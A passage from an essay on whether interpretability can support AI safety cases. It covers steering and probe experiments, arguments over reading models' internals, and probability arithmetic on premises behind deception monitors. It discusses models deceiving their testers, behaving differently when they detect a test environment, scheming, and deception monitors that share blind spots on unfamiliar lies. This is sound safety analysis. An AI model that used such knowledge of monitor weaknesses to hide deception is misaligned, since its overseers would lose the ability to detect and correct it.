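If the output step fails, that doesn't prove that a concept is encoded non-linearly, because the concept could lie along a direction that the output step doesn't use. Billa also tested only single-token answers, and deception rarely depends on just one token.

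Steering can also change a model's judgment with little effect on its behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio steered a model towards treating real conversations as high-stakes. Its judgment of a low-stakes conversation shifted by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes ones. But when the steered model wrote its own replies, another model rated how strongly they showed the behaviour, and the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

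For sycophancy, one setting had the opposite effect, making the replies extremely sycophantic and much less coherent while the model's judgments moved away from sycophancy. In all these tests, the researchers tried to produce a behaviour that was absent. Safety usually requires suppressing an existing behaviour, which they warn may work differently.

Even a good truth direction may not help make a model truthful. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along their general truth direction made it slightly worse.

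### Reading a model as a safeguard

Amodei argues that developers need to look inside models despite these difficulties, because behavioural tests are unreliable when a model is trying to deceive its testers. He compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and that developers could repeat as they try to fix each problem. He says Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

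As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. However, the teams knew there was a flaw to find. A safety check has to justify the conclusion that nothing is wrong, which is harder.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from about 2022, argues against relying on such methods. It compares large networks to ecosystems and brains, which may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing can predict what they will do faster than letting them run. Complete access to a network's numbers wouldn't change this. The essay recommends simple measures, such as limiting what an AI can do, and broad predictions based on sound first principles, which it expects to be reliable but limited in scope.

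In a comment on the essay, a reader called Erik wrote that safety may need only broad predictions. We can't predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether the AI is still in a test environment, and see what happens when they change its result. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in the essay that ruled it out.

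Erik's reply refutes the strongest form of the objection, since learning whether a model is lying doesn't require predicting every word it will write. But whether an answer is deceptive is already a broad question, and probes still perform badly on it with unfamiliar data. Interpretability can add evidence to a safety case, especially when it finds a problem that behavioural tests missed. Finding no problem is much weaker evidence, unless the same tools have reliably found that kind of problem in similar models.

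### Multiplying the premises

Suppose a company argues that its monitor will catch deception. The argument has four premises: the model represents its own deception, one direction covers every kind that matters, the probe has found that direction, and the probe will still work after the model's next round of training. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

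0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The 80% is only for illustration. The result is the chance that this argument is sound, and the model could still be safe for some other reason.

The premises probably aren't independent. For example, if one direction covers every kind of deception, a probe is more likely to find it. The chance that all four premises are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If the first has an 80% chance of being true and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones are true, the total rises to 69%. If all four are always true or false together, it is 80%. If no two are ever false together, their 20% chances of failure add up to 80%, and the total is only 20%. So if we know only that each premise is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

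A backup monitor helps less when it tends to make the same errors as the first. If two monitors each miss 20% of lies and their errors are independent, only 4% of lies will get past both. But if both miss the same unfamiliar kind of lie, as many as 20% may get past both, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Probes trained on similar datasets are likely to share such weaknesses.

Showing that a system is safe is much harder than showing that a danger is possible, because every route to disaster has to be closed, while one sound argument is enough to show a possible danger. If three independent arguments for a danger each have a 41% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. If ten independent routes to disaster are each 95% likely to be closed, the chance that all are closed is only about 60%.

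One maze-solving network was enough to prove that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but even a thousand well-behaved networks wouldn't prove that the next one will behave well. Similarly, the counting argument can show that a schemer is possible if training leaves at least one suitable goal open. Showing that schemers are likely would also require an account of how training selects among goals, which is still missing. An argument with a 41% chance of being sound is a good reason to test a model further if it concludes that the model is dangerous, but a poor reason to release the model if it concludes that the model is safe.
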